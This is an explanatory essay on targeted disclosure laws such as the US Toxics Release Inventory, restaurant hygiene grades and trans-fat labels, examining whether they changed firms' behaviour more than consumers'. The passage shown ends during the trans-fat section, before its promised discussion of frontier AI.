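# Disclosure Laws That Changed Producers More Than Consumers, and What They Imply for Frontier AI

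## What is a targeted transparency law, and who is supposed to react to it?

A targeted transparency law makes firms publish specific, standardised facts about their products or practices in order to reduce a particular harm. The law does not limit the harm itself, so a factory may go on releasing a toxic chemical, and a baker may go on using an unhealthy fat, provided they publish the amount. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) traces the approach in the United States back to at least 1906, when Congress passed a food and drug law that required accurate labels. Legislators have since applied it to company accounts, cars, mortgages and drinking water, and recent laws place similar requirements on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

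The usual justification for these laws is that people who know more will choose better. Yet the best-known cases are well known largely because of how firms responded. Most of the evidence comes from three American laws.

In 1986, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires manufacturers to report each year how much of each toxic chemical each of their factories releases. The figures go into a public database, but the reporting law does not limit how much firms may release.

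A 2003 federal rule required food manufacturers to state on the nutrition label how much trans fat a product contains. Trans fats come mostly from partially hardened vegetable oils and raise the risk of heart disease, but the rule did not ban them.

Since 1998, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post in their windows the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors use a 100-point checklist and deduct points for problems such as rodent droppings, re-served food and poor hand-washing.

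### What belongs in the category

The term "targeted transparency" comes from Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of eighteen such policies. They define it as a policy that compels companies or other organisations to give a broad audience "standardized, comparable, and disaggregated information regarding specific products or practices" for a public purpose. "Disaggregated" means that each figure describes one product or factory; an industry total would give nobody a reason to avoid a particular firm. The book's second chapter, *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, counts 133 federal rules that met a strict version of this definition between 1996 and 2005.

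Several policies resemble targeted transparency but work differently. A warning gives an instruction without the facts behind it. American toy packages, for example, carry choking notices that don't show parents how large the danger is. In a public education campaign, such as the one the British government began in 2003 to persuade people to eat less salt, the government addresses the public and firms publish nothing new. Freedom-of-information laws open existing government files to anyone who asks, with the general aim of an informed public. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* reports that fifteen years after Congress passed the federal act of 1966, businesses made 82 percent of the requests, the press 9 percent, and individuals and public interest groups together 1 percent. *Targeted Transparency* (2022), a law review article, describes growing unease about the cost of these broad open-government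 laws while targeted requirements on companies have spread.

Command-and-control regulation sets limits or prescribes methods, with penalties for breach. A manager can check whether a factory complies with a limit, but under a disclosure law the manager has to infer from the reactions of customers, investors or neighbours whether they find the published figure acceptable. Fung and colleagues call this an ambiguous signal, and point out that both the company and these groups remain free to do nothing.

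A disclosure law still has to be enforced, and it has to specify its purpose, who must disclose, which facts, in what form and where, and what happens to firms that fail to report. These details are political compromises, some of them large. The 1990 law on nutrition labels exempted restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets. The Toxics Release Inventory counts pounds of each chemical without adjusting for toxicity. It also relies on the factories' own estimates, which can differ from the amounts they actually released. Restaurants in Los Angeles have less room to exaggerate, because county inspectors assign their grades.

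One detail usually stays vague. These laws specify who must disclose, but they seldom specify who should read the result beyond "the public".

### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues use what they call an action cycle to explain how disclosure is meant to work. For example, a restaurant in Los Angeles posts a B for hygiene. Passers-by notice the card and understand it easily because they know letter grades from school. Some eat somewhere else. The owner notices the empty tables, connects them with the card, and cleans the kitchen.

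Two changes reduced the risk of food poisoning in this story. Diners moved to cleaner restaurants, which is a consumer response because buyers chose differently among products that stayed the same. The owner then improved the kitchen, which is a producer response and protects even customers who never looked at the window.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) divides the cycle into six steps because it counts perceiving and acting separately on each side. Every step can fail. Since 1983 American employers have had to provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals in the workplace, but one study cited in the paper found that workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Many who did understand had no other job to go to. Failures on the firm's side get less attention. A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising when better-informed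 shoppers buy less of its sugary brands. A car maker that correctly understands how buyers are responding may still need three or four years to redesign the car.

Even a complete cycle can fail to achieve the law's aim. Suppose shoppers read biscuit labels and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat. Fung and colleagues would say that the law had effects but was not effective, because it changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

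They use "embeddedness" to explain why some cycles run and others stall. Information is embedded when it enters the routines by which people already make decisions. People have little time and choose by rules of thumb, so new information has to be useful to them, available when and where they decide, and easy to understand at a glance. A restaurant grade posted in the window meets all three conditions. The same grade in an online database would fail for most diners, because few would look it up before choosing where to eat. Pollution data would be most useful to people searching for a house, but estate agents do not hand out the inventory.

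The same tests apply to the firm's routines. Buyers' reactions must affect something managers care about and reach them through channels they already watch, and managers must be able to recognize them as reactions to the disclosure. Restaurant owners check their takings every night, but a hospital may have no way to learn that a patient went elsewhere because of its published death rates. In this account, the most effective laws are embedded in the routines of both buyers and firms.

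Sometimes an intermediary uses disclosed information that consumers don't routinely use themselves. Hardly any mortgage applicants study a bank's lending statistics, but community groups used the statistics American banks must publish to document racial discrimination, then pressed the banks to change. The banks were most attentive when they wanted to merge, because regulators then reviewed their lending.

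Fung and colleagues rated eight policies on this scale. Restaurant grades scored high for both users and firms. Nutrition labels scored high for some shoppers, low for others, and moderate for manufacturers. The toxics inventory scored low for users and low to moderate for firms. These ratings are the judgements of three scholars who already knew the outcomes, and should be treated as such. But the inventory's low score is hard to reconcile with the theory, because reported releases fell by half within ten years. Either the inventory influenced factories through something other than ordinary readers, or it gets credit for a fall that had other causes.

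### Firms that move first

A firm can respond to a disclosure law before the public does. According to the 2004 paper by Fung and colleagues, manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier product lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Some manufacturers pledged to cut pollution by as much as 90 percent. Weil and colleagues cite research that found that water utilities required to disclose contaminants also acted early.

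They favour the explanation that managers act on their guesses about how customers, employees or investors will react. Firms may also have other reasons, including what they learn by measuring their own pollution. Pledging to cut pollution is easier than cutting it, so the promises alone prove little. But if the explanation is right, the public can influence a firm simply because managers expect a reaction. A study could then find that shoppers hardly changed what they bought, and it would still be wrong to conclude that they had no influence on the firm.

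### Why firms do not simply disclose on their own

According to an argument known as unravelling, none of these laws should be necessary. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose three restaurants have hygiene scores of 90, 70 and 50, and each owner knows their own restaurant's score and can prove it at no cost. Diners know the three scores but not which restaurant has which, so they treat every restaurant as a 70, the average. The owner of the restaurant with 90 therefore gains by proving its score. Diners then expect an average of 60 from the other two, so the owner of the restaurant with 70 gains by proving its score too. Diners can then work out that the last restaurant has a 50. With more restaurants the process takes more steps, but all except the worst still disclose and diners can identify the worst by its silence, so a disclosure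 law would add only paperwork.

The reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but it needs many of them, and each assumption about the sellers and buyers can fail. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, lists why sellers do not unravel in this way as its first theoretical issue. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) treats the general problem as a "persuasion game", in which sellers choose what verifiable information to show and buyers decide what to infer from what is missing.

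*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler) identifies sellers' knowledge of their own quality as essential to the result, but sellers may lack that knowledge. A food company that has never measured its trans fat has nothing to reveal, so buyers cannot treat its silence as a sign of a bad product. Proof may also cost a firm more than it would gain from disclosing. Buyers may not notice that a fact is missing, or may not know what a normal figure is. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers weigh them differently, a firm may prefer silence even if disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad.

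Restaurant hygiene grades offer a direct test of unravelling. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced grades much like those of Los Angeles but let each restaurant decide whether to publish. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58 percent of the subsequent inspections, up to 2013, led to a grade online, which is far short of unravelling. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to publish, but among those with an A, the better ones published less often than the weaker ones. Their best explanation is that restaurants with a weak A or a strong B publish to stand out, while the best restaurants stay silent to show confidence.

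The argument is weaker still for pollution. It depends on customers paying less for products they suspect are bad. Most people who live downwind of a chemical plant aren't its customers, so the plant loses no sales when they assume the worst about its pollution.

### Separating producers from consumers

When a harm falls after a disclosure law, simple arithmetic can divide the fall between the two responses. Write E for average exposure, for instance the grams of trans fat in an average serving sold. It is the sum, over all products, of each product's market share multiplied by its harmful content:

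E = Σ (share × content)

The consumer part of the change is the change in shares, valued at the old content. The producer part is the change in content, valued at the new shares:

change in E = Σ (new share − old share) × old content + Σ new share × (new content − old content)

The two parts add up exactly to the total. An invented market with two products shows how it works.

| Product | Share before | Share after | Content before | Content after |
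|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 54% | 3 g | 0.5 g |
| B | 40% | 46% | 0 g | 0 g |

Trans fat exposure falls from 1.8 g (0.60 × 3) to 0.27 g (0.54 × 0.5), a drop of 1.53 g. Shoppers who left product A account for 0.18 g of the drop (0.06 × 3), and the new recipe accounts for the other 1.35 g (0.54 × 2.5), or 88 percent of the total. Product B contributes nothing because it contains no trans fat at either date.

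An equally valid calculation values the recipe change at the old shares and the shift in shares at the new content. The producer's part then becomes 0.60 × 2.5 = 1.5 g, or 98 percent, and the shoppers' part falls to 0.03 g. The two calculations differ in how they count shoppers who left a product that was itself improving, and a careful study states which one it uses.

Researchers have applied the method to Britain's salt programme, which combined an education campaign with voluntary targets for reformulation, meaning changes to the ingredients of products that stay on sale. The programme was not a disclosure law, but it allows the same comparison between producers and consumers. *The importance of product reformulation versus consumer choice in improving diet quality* (Griffith, O'Connell and Smith, 2014) attributes the whole decline in the saltiness of household grocery purchases to firms.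 According to a summary by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, *Product reformulation effective in reducing dietary salt intake*, the average salt content of those purchases fell by 5.1 percent between 2005 and 2011. Firms' changes alone would have lowered it by 6.5 percent, but shoppers offset part of that by drifting towards saltier products.

Gressier, Sassi and Frost (2021), in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, used food diaries, which also cover meals outside the home. Between 2008/09 and 2016/17, the sodium in an average 100 g of food and drink fell from 94.8 to 78.7 mg. Using the original quantities consumed to measure the effect of recipe changes, they attribute 12.0 mg of the fall to reformulation and 1.6 mg to people switching between products. The remaining 2.5 mg came from products that entered or left the diaries. This part is hard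 to attribute to producers or consumers, because a salty soup can disappear from the diaries when its maker withdraws it or when people stop eating it. When the researchers excluded drinks, switching raised sodium slightly instead of lowering it.

The arithmetic shows where a change happened but not why. A manufacturer may have altered a recipe because of the label, a lawsuit, a cheaper oil or a new study about heart disease, and the change would count toward the producer part in every case. The parts can also affect each other. IFS raises the possibility that some households bought saltier products because their usual ones had become blander.

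### Did the law cause the change?

Researchers need a comparison to identify the cause of a change, and the most common method is difference-in-differences. Suppose hospital admissions for food poisoning fall from 100 to 80 a year in a county that introduces restaurant grades. Over the same period, they fall from 100 to 90 in similar counties without grades. Something other than the grades, perhaps better refrigeration, was reducing food poisoning in all of these counties. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives the estimated effect of the grades, which is 10 fewer admissions a year.

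The estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the grades, which nobody can check directly. If restaurants clean up in the year before the grades begin, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect, and the estimate comes out too small. Spillovers also make it too small. A food company that changes its recipe for one state will often change it for all of them, so the comparison group improves along with the group under the law.

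A placebo test checks the assumption indirectly. The researcher runs the same analysis where no policy changed, for example by pretending that the grades arrived three years earlier or by using a county that never had them. The estimated effect should be close to zero. If the method finds a fall of 10 admissions there too, the original fall of 10 is no longer evidence that the grades had an effect. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because an analysis can correctly find no effect in years without a policy change and still miss a shock that arrived at the same time as the law.

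These methods work well for local restaurant grades, because restaurants in most other places had no grades. They are harder to apply to national rules. The trans-fat label covered packaged food across the whole country, so researchers have to look for comparisons among exempt sellers or in other countries. The toxics inventory also lacks official data from before the law, because many companies had never added up their releases until the law required it.

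## Did the Toxics Release Inventory make factories pollute less?

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. The leak injured an estimated 100,000 people and killed an estimated 2,000, though some later estimates of the death toll are many times higher. Shortly afterwards, a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. The accidents added urgency to claims that Americans had a right to know which dangerous chemicals their local factories handled. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

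Preparing for accidents was a large part of the act's purpose, as its name suggests. According to *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* (Bui and Helgeson, 2007), Congress meant the inventory to help communities, health workers and emergency crews prepare for another disaster like Bhopal. The inventory became known as a way to reduce everyday pollution later, when the reported figures fell.

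*Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop, describes who must report. A factory reports on a chemical if it has at least ten full-time employees and, within a year, manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Because these thresholds depend on how much of the chemical the factory handles, it must report even if it releases very little. For each such chemical, the factory states how many pounds it released to air, water and land, and how many it sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling.

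Only manufacturers had to report at first. EPA later added other industries, including mines, power stations that burn coal or oil, and hazardous-waste sites. The list of chemicals has grown from about 300 to 827, though factories reported on only 522 of them for 2022, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*.

EPA can fine a company $27,500 a day for each failure to report. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, count 683 facilities fined in the first five years. But the reporting law sets no limit on emissions, so a factory that reports emitting a million pounds has still complied.

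### The fall in reported releases

Releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, notes that reported releases fell by over half in 22 states and rose in only three states and the District of Columbia. Fung and O'Rourke wrote in 2000 that the inventory had arguably "dramatically outperformed all other EPA regulations" of the previous decade in reducing toxic pollution, at a fraction of their cost (quoted in Harrison and Antweiler 2001, *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information*).

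Most of the reduction in releases came in the first five years. Currie and Schmieder estimate that releases fell about 40 percent from 1988 to 1999, which suggests little further decline after the mid-1990s.

Recent totals are a poor measure of what happened at the factories Congress had in mind in 1986, because they cover a different group of polluters. For 2023, EPA counted 3.3 billion pounds of releases, 21 percent less than ten years earlier. About two-thirds of the total was waste disposed of on land, largely by metal mines, which did not report in the early years. In its analysis of the 2022 data, EPA (2024) attributed most of the ten-year decline to metal mines, and the decline in air pollution mainly to power stations. It also recorded a 1 percent rise between 2021 and 2022, which came from natural gas processing plants, many of them reporting for the first time.

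### How much of the fall was real?

The lack of national figures from before the inventory makes it hard to tell how much of the reported 45 percent fall was due to disclosure. If releases had already been falling by 5 percent a year before 1988, six more years at that rate would have produced a 26 percent fall, more than half of the reported decline, even without disclosure. If releases had been rising instead, the law's effect might be larger than the reported fall.

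Observers widely regard the figures from 1987, the first year of reporting, as unreliable, so most researchers start with 1988. The starting year affects the results. Bui calculates that oil refineries' total releases fell by nearly 80 percent from 1988 to 1995, but by about 90 percent if the count starts in 1987.

EPA also does little to check the factories' own estimates. Harrison and Antweiler report that it inspects only about 3 percent of the reports it receives. A factory could show a false decline by switching to an estimation method that gives lower figures, though not by understating its releases by the same proportion every year. An EPA study in 1991 found that changes in estimation methods were among the three most common reasons for reported reductions, along with lower production and efforts to create less waste.

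Both sides of the debate cite the best-known audit, by Natan and Miller in 1998. Harrison and Antweiler cite its finding that more than half of the reductions in "production-related waste" were paper reductions, such as moving waste into a category that no longer had to be reported. Currie and Schmieder cite its finding that changes in plant operations and production levels explained over 90 percent of the reductions in releases. The findings are compatible because they measure different quantities. Production-related waste includes material that a factory recycles, treats or burns for energy, and a factory can reduce that total by relabelling a by-product. The release figures were much more reliable, although cuts caused by lower production may disappear when business recovers.

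De Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with monitored concentrations in the air and found that the factories understated their emissions of lead and nitric acid, according to Currie and Schmieder. Koehler and Spengler found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry. A search for non-reporters in Minnesota found many companies, but most were small polluters, and including them barely changed the totals.

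The reporting thresholds can also make a reduction look larger than it is. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases 1,900. It is now below the threshold and no longer has to report, so its releases in the inventory drop from 2,000 pounds to zero, although the true reduction is only 5 percent.

Researchers can't tell from the national data how often this happens, because factories don't report how much of each chemical they use. Massachusetts requires that information, and its form has an optional question about why a factory stopped reporting a chemical. Lori Snyder (later Bennear) used both in her paper for the EPA workshop. She found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next. Factories gave a reason in 1,271 of them, and in two-thirds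 of those they were still using the chemical, but in amounts below the threshold. Snyder predicted the reason in the other cases from the factory's industry, its past releases, the year, and how close it had been to the threshold.

She then estimated how much pollution could be missing. Her worst case assumes that every factory that fell below the threshold kept releasing the last amount it had reported. Total releases in Massachusetts would have fallen by 31 percent between 1991 and 1999, instead of the reported 54 percent, so roughly 40 percent of the reported decline would not be real. When she counted only the factories that said they had fallen below the threshold, the maximum dropped to 15 percent of the decline in total releases and 17 percent of the decline in on-site releases. The true share is probably lower than the worst case, since a factory that uses less of a chemical will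 usually release less of it.

Snyder did not extend these figures to the whole country. Massachusetts factories reported releasing about 23,000 pounds on average, compared with 166,000 pounds elsewhere, so more of them may have been close to a threshold. But the federal thresholds are higher than the state's, which could make the problem worse nationally.

The thresholds distort comparisons between factories even more than they distort the trend. In Snyder's worst case, 66 percent of the factories ranked in the cleanest quarter belonged in a dirtier one. The inventory could easily have misled a resident who used it to check whether the local plant was cleaner than most.

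Health data offer some independent support for the reported figures. Currie and Schmieder matched releases to birth records in the larger American counties and found that when reported releases of certain chemicals rose, babies were born earlier and lighter, and more of them died. The effects were larger for chemicals thought to harm foetal development than for other toxic chemicals, and larger for leaks near the ground than for smoke from tall stacks, which travels further and is more often treated. This pattern would be hard to explain if the reported changes had not really happened. Currie and Schmieder estimate that reductions in three chemicals could account for about 3.9 percent of the fall in infant mortality over the period, but their findings do not show what caused those reductions.

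### What happened at oil refineries

A factory can also lower its reported figures by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one, which may be just as harmful. In most industries, researchers are unlikely to detect this. Bui chose to study petroleum refineries partly because they have few opportunities for such substitution, since crude oil makes up over 90 percent of their input. Refineries are also few in number, use stable and well-understood technology, and reported some of the largest reductions of any industry.

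Bui linked each refinery's reports of toxic releases to confidential census data on its inputs, products and spending on pollution control. She added data on each state's toxics policies and each county's air quality. Her main measure was toxic intensity, the pounds of toxic chemicals a refinery releases in a year for each barrel of oil it can process in a day. The average was about 8.7 pounds.

Refineries reduced their toxic releases even though national refinery output rose from 14.6 million barrels a day in 1987 to 16.0 million in 1995. The mix of products also moved towards petrol and jet fuel, which Bui associates with higher toxic releases, so it should have made pollution worse. Three groups of listed chemicals, including sulphuric acid and toluene, made up 20 to 25 percent of refineries' toxic releases. Refineries used more of these chemicals in 1992 than in 1987 but released between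 1.7 and 22 percent less, so they were wasting less of what they used. The improvement seems to have had little effect on productivity, which fell by only about 1.2 percent even with a large drop in toxic intensity.

Between 1988 and 1995, refineries' toxic air pollution fell by about 40 percent, or 42 million pounds, while their toxic water pollution rose by 54 percent, or less than 3 million pounds. Some pollution may have moved from air to water, but the rise in water pollution was too small to explain much of the fall in air pollution.

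So refineries did become cleaner. Bui then looked for the reason in the rules refineries faced for other pollutants. The Clean Air Act sets national standards for common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot. In counties that miss the standards, called "non-attainment" areas, factories face much stricter command-and-control regulation, which often requires them to install pollution-control equipment. These rules were not aimed at the chemicals in the inventory, and a county's toxic releases don't affect whether it is classed as non-attainment.

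Refineries in non-attainment counties had a toxic intensity 2.6 pounds lower than refineries elsewhere, or about 30 percent of the average, after adjusting for each refinery's starting level. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also released fewer toxic chemicals into the air. The most natural explanation is that equipment installed to meet ordinary air pollution rules also captured toxic chemicals. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act tightened many of these rules just as the inventory was being credited with reducing pollution.

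State policy also made a difference. By 2004 about 35 states had added to the federal law. Bui found no benefit from state programmes that offered only extra reporting, education, grants or technical help. But some states also set a numerical goal, such as halving releases of listed chemicals within a set number of years. After a state adopted a goal, its refineries had a toxic intensity at least 10 pounds lower than refineries in states without one.

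That estimate is larger than the average intensity in the whole sample. Refineries in the states with goals had started out much dirtier, at 53 pounds compared with 25 to 32 elsewhere, so they had more to cut. Bui adjusts for the starting level and finds no sign that pollution influenced which states adopted strict policies, but the direction of the result is still more believable than its size.

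She concludes that disclosure probably reduced refinery pollution, but mainly because state governments used the figures to demand more of refineries. She thinks people have overestimated the effect of the inventory and underestimated the effect of ordinary air-pollution rules.

### Circuit boards and Canada

Bui and Helgeson repeated the analysis for makers of printed circuit boards, which connect the chips inside electronic devices. American manufacturers' reported toxic releases fell by more than 96 percent between 1988 and 2003. Much of the industry moved to Asia during this period, and the plants that closed or stopped reporting had been much dirtier than those that stayed. But pollution per board also fell, from 0.03 to 0.004 pounds, and the 24 plants that reported throughout cut their releases by 83 percent.

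As with refineries, plants in non-attainment counties, where air rules were stricter, were cleaner. Bui and Helgeson estimate that releases would have been more than twice as high without the stricter rules. State reduction goals were again associated with larger cuts, even though many of those states had no penalties for missing them. The researchers suspect that firms made these cuts to avoid tougher laws later.

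But one of their results favours disclosure. In 1990 the average plant in a county that met the air standards, where the rules were weaker, released over six times as much as the average plant in a county that failed them. By 2003 plants under the weaker rules had cut their releases by 97 percent and those under the stricter rules by 67 percent, which closed the gap. Strict local air rules can't explain why the plants not subject to them improved the most. Disclosure might, because the owners of the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from publication. But the dirtiest plants also had the cheapest improvements left to make, and equipment developed for strict counties could have spread to the rest of the industry.

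Canada created a similar register, the National Pollutant Release Inventory, in 1993. Releases at the reporting sites fell by 30 percent in its first five years, but much of that decline seems to have come from regulation rather than disclosure. Harrison and Antweiler found that ten of the factories that reported in both 1993 and 1998 accounted for 73 percent of the reduction at such factories. About half came from a single paint-pigment plant in Quebec owned by Kronos Canada, which had changed its process after federal and provincial authorities took enforcement action against it. Many of the other large reductions came from pulp and paper mills, the only industry to face new national discharge rules during the period.

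Without Kronos and the mills, releases rose by 7 percent. When Harrison and Antweiler weighted each chemical by a measure of its toxicity, the 30 percent fall for all reporting factories became a 9 percent rise, because the mix had become more toxic even as its total weight fell. Much of the waste also went somewhere less visible, as releases to surface water fell by 85 percent while the amount that factories injected underground rose by 77 percent.

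This is the clearest case of a disclosure law being credited with reductions that other laws caused, although it does not prove that the Canadian inventory had no effect. Releases at the remaining factories might have risen by more than 7 percent without it, and Canada has no earlier figures either. The toxicity weights also don't account for how many people each chemical reaches. Still, anyone who credits disclosure with the Canadian decline has to explain why so little of it remains after excluding two groups of regulated polluters.

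Harrison and Antweiler also compared factories whose chemicals were already regulated under Canada's main environmental law with factories whose chemicals the government had only declared toxic. Large factories and heavy polluters cut their toxicity-weighted releases considerably more when they faced regulation than when regulation was only a possibility.

### Did investors punish polluters?

A chemical plant's neighbours are seldom its customers, so researchers looked for pressure from shareholders instead. They used event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price on the day of an announcement with the change expected from the rest of the market's movement that day. The difference is called an abnormal return. If the market rises by 1 percent and a company that usually moves with it falls by 1 percent, the abnormal return is minus 2 percent.

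Hamilton (1995) and Konar and Cohen (1997) both found that companies' stock returns were significantly lower than expected when EPA published the inventory. Hamilton also found that companies with large releases attracted more press coverage, and that investors reacted less when they already had reason to think of a company as a polluter. According to Harrison and Antweiler, Konar and Cohen found that companies that received more bad publicity about their releases cut them more than their peers did over the next three years.

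Khanna and colleagues (1998) studied chemical companies over several years of announcements. They concluded that a single announcement might not affect investors, but that repeated reports let investors see which companies were improving and which were falling behind. Companies that lost value went on to release less at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere. The total of releases and off-site disposal did not fall, so at least in these companies, investor pressure seems to have moved the waste without reducing it.

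Bui found a statistical problem in these studies. EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, so anything else that moves the industry's shares that day affects all the companies at once. In 1990, EPA released the figures on the same day that OPEC, the oil exporters' group, announced a price increase. If the shares of fifty oil companies rise together on such a day, the fifty increases are closer to one independent observation than to fifty.

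The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average return assumes that the companies' abnormal returns are independent. If each has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N companies is:

variance of average = (σ² / N) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If returns are independent, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. With 50 companies and a correlation of only 0.1, it equals 5.9. The true standard error is then about 2.4 times the one the usual formula gives, so a result that looked significant may be just noise.

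Bui's data show how much this could matter. When EPA first published the figures, in June 1989, the oil companies that had reported releases lost 0.7 percent more than the market predicted. The standard error was 0.3, so the loss was statistically significant by the usual test. If the standard error were 2.4 times larger, it would be about as large as the loss, which would no longer be significant.

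Bui grouped the oil companies that reported releases into one portfolio and those with none to report into another. Across 50 days around the announcements, each portfolio had unusual returns on four days, while chance alone would produce two or three. For the reporting companies, two of the four were positive and two were negative. Companies whose releases had risen since the previous year did no worse than those whose releases had fallen.

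The correction removes the evidence for oil companies and weakens the earlier studies, but it does not show that investors in other industries ignored the figures. Investors knew without a government database that oil refineries pollute, and Hamilton's results suggest that they react less to news about companies they already distrust.

Neighbours might have pressed factories to pollute less if disclosure lowered house prices, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Bui and Mayer (2002) found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, while Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2006) found that pollution disclosures lowered the value of nearby homes.

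### Which disclosures and which factories

If ordinary people find the inventory's figures hard to use, explaining them should help. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp tested this in *Information Disclosure Policy* by comparing states that simply passed on the raw figures for local plants with states that turned them into reports and analysis. Passing on raw figures lowered the pounds of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks, and in some instances it was counterproductive. Processing the data significantly reduced health risks.

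The difference makes sense because the inventory does not adjust for toxicity. A factory that wants a better total will cut whichever chemical is cheapest to cut, so readers need an estimate of the risk to tell whether the danger has fallen. States that analysed their data may also have been more serious about pollution in other ways, which is hard to rule out when comparing states. EPA has recently provided less analysis with a separate set of air-pollution data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026), the agency published its latest air toxics figures in April 2026 only as raw downloads, without cancer-risk estimates for the first time in nearly 25 years.

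Local campaigners may have made a difference too. In another paper for the EPA workshop, Kraft, Abel and Stephan looked at over 11,000 facilities between 1991 and 1997. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of facilities cutting their releases to facilities increasing them. This could be because the groups used the data to pressure factories, or because the same states elected stricter regulators. The paper also mentions two surveys of industry. In one, more than half of corporate leaders said that pressure from community activists had affected their company's behaviour, but in the other, facilities most often attributed their reductions to complying with regulations and protecting employees' health.

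Changes to the inventory should provide better tests. In 1995 EPA added more than 200 chemicals to the list at once, so factories had to publish figures they had previously kept private. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) followed 243 of these chemicals at 38,086 facilities over the next six years.

On average, reported releases of the new chemicals went up, so what the researchers call improvement was a slower increase. On their logarithmic scale, releases rose by 0.42 at facilities in the same city as their company's headquarters and by 0.68 at facilities further away. They rose by 0.40 at privately owned facilities and by 0.75 at those owned by companies listed on the stock market. The ownership result fits poorly with the theory that shareholders drive the response, since releases rose more at the listed companies' facilities. Bui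 and Helgeson likewise found that circuit-board plants with publicly traded owners were dirtier than others and did not improve faster.

The effect of a facility's size is less certain. In the 2011 draft, large facilities did better than small ones. In the final version, which two of the researchers summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, large facilities did worse where there were few others nearby and no differently elsewhere. The two researchers suggest that a dominant local employer can safely ignore its neighbours. *How firms respond to mandatory information disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2013), the published article, also reports faster improvement at facilities close to others owned by the same company.

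These results help explain why some factories respond more than others. They can't show whether disclosure reduced pollution, because all of the facilities had to disclose and none had published figures for the new chemicals before 1995. Each expansion of the inventory has the same weakness. For example, the natural gas plants that first reported for 2022 have no official 2021 figures to compare them with. A convincing test would need measurements of releases from before and after disclosure became compulsory, and a similar group of factories that never had to disclose.

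### How much credit disclosure deserves

No study supports a national percentage for how much the Toxics Release Inventory reduced pollution. The effect could have been larger than the reported 45 percent fall, because production was growing in some industries and releases might otherwise have risen. But some of the fall came from factories that dropped below a reporting threshold, and some, at least in the two American industries that researchers have studied closely, came from rules about other pollutants. The evidence that investors punished polluters is weaker than it first appeared, and nobody has shown that customers did.

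The best evidence that disclosure reduced pollution involves governments using the inventory's figures. A state needs a count of toxic releases to set a sensible goal of halving them and to check whether its factories have met it. EPA relied on the same figures for its 33/50 programme, which invited thousands of companies to cut 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. If pollution fell because of a state goal, the drop was due partly to the inventory, which supplied the figures, and partly to the state's decision to act on them.

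This would also explain why Fung and colleagues gave the inventory a low score for how much it figured in the public's everyday decisions. Officials and campaigners could use the figures even if house-hunters and shoppers never saw them. Factories became cleaner, and disclosure probably deserves some of the credit, but much less than it received in the 1990s.

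## Did trans-fat labels change recipes or shopping?

The effect of trans-fat labels is easier to check than that of the Toxics Release Inventory, because researchers can measure trans fat in people's blood instead of relying only on what firms report.

Partially hydrogenated oil is the main source of trans fat. Manufacturers make it by adding hydrogen to liquid vegetable oil, which turns the oil semi-solid and changes the shape of some of its fat molecules. According to Downs, Thow and Leeder (2013), in *The effectiveness of policies for reducing dietary trans fat*, food companies like it because it is cheap, keeps for a long time, works well in baking and withstands repeated heating. The industry began using large amounts of it in the 1960s, after public health campaigns had told people to eat less animal fat. Trans fat turned out to be harmful too, because it raises LDL cholesterol, the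 kind that clogs arteries. Meat and dairy products naturally contain small amounts of trans fat, but health officials worry mainly about the industrial kind.

In 1994 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a campaign group, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add trans fat to the nutrition label. The agency proposed a rule in 1999 and finalized it in July 2003. Under FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003), manufacturers had until 1 January 2006 to list the grams of trans fat per serving on a separate line below saturated fat. Restaurants were exempt unless they made a nutrition claim.

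Manufacturers round trans fat below 5 grams per serving to the nearest half gram, except that anything under 0.5 grams becomes zero. Someone who eats five servings with 0.4 grams each consumes 2 grams of trans fat from food labeled "0 g." The only clue is the phrase "partially hydrogenated" in the ingredient list.

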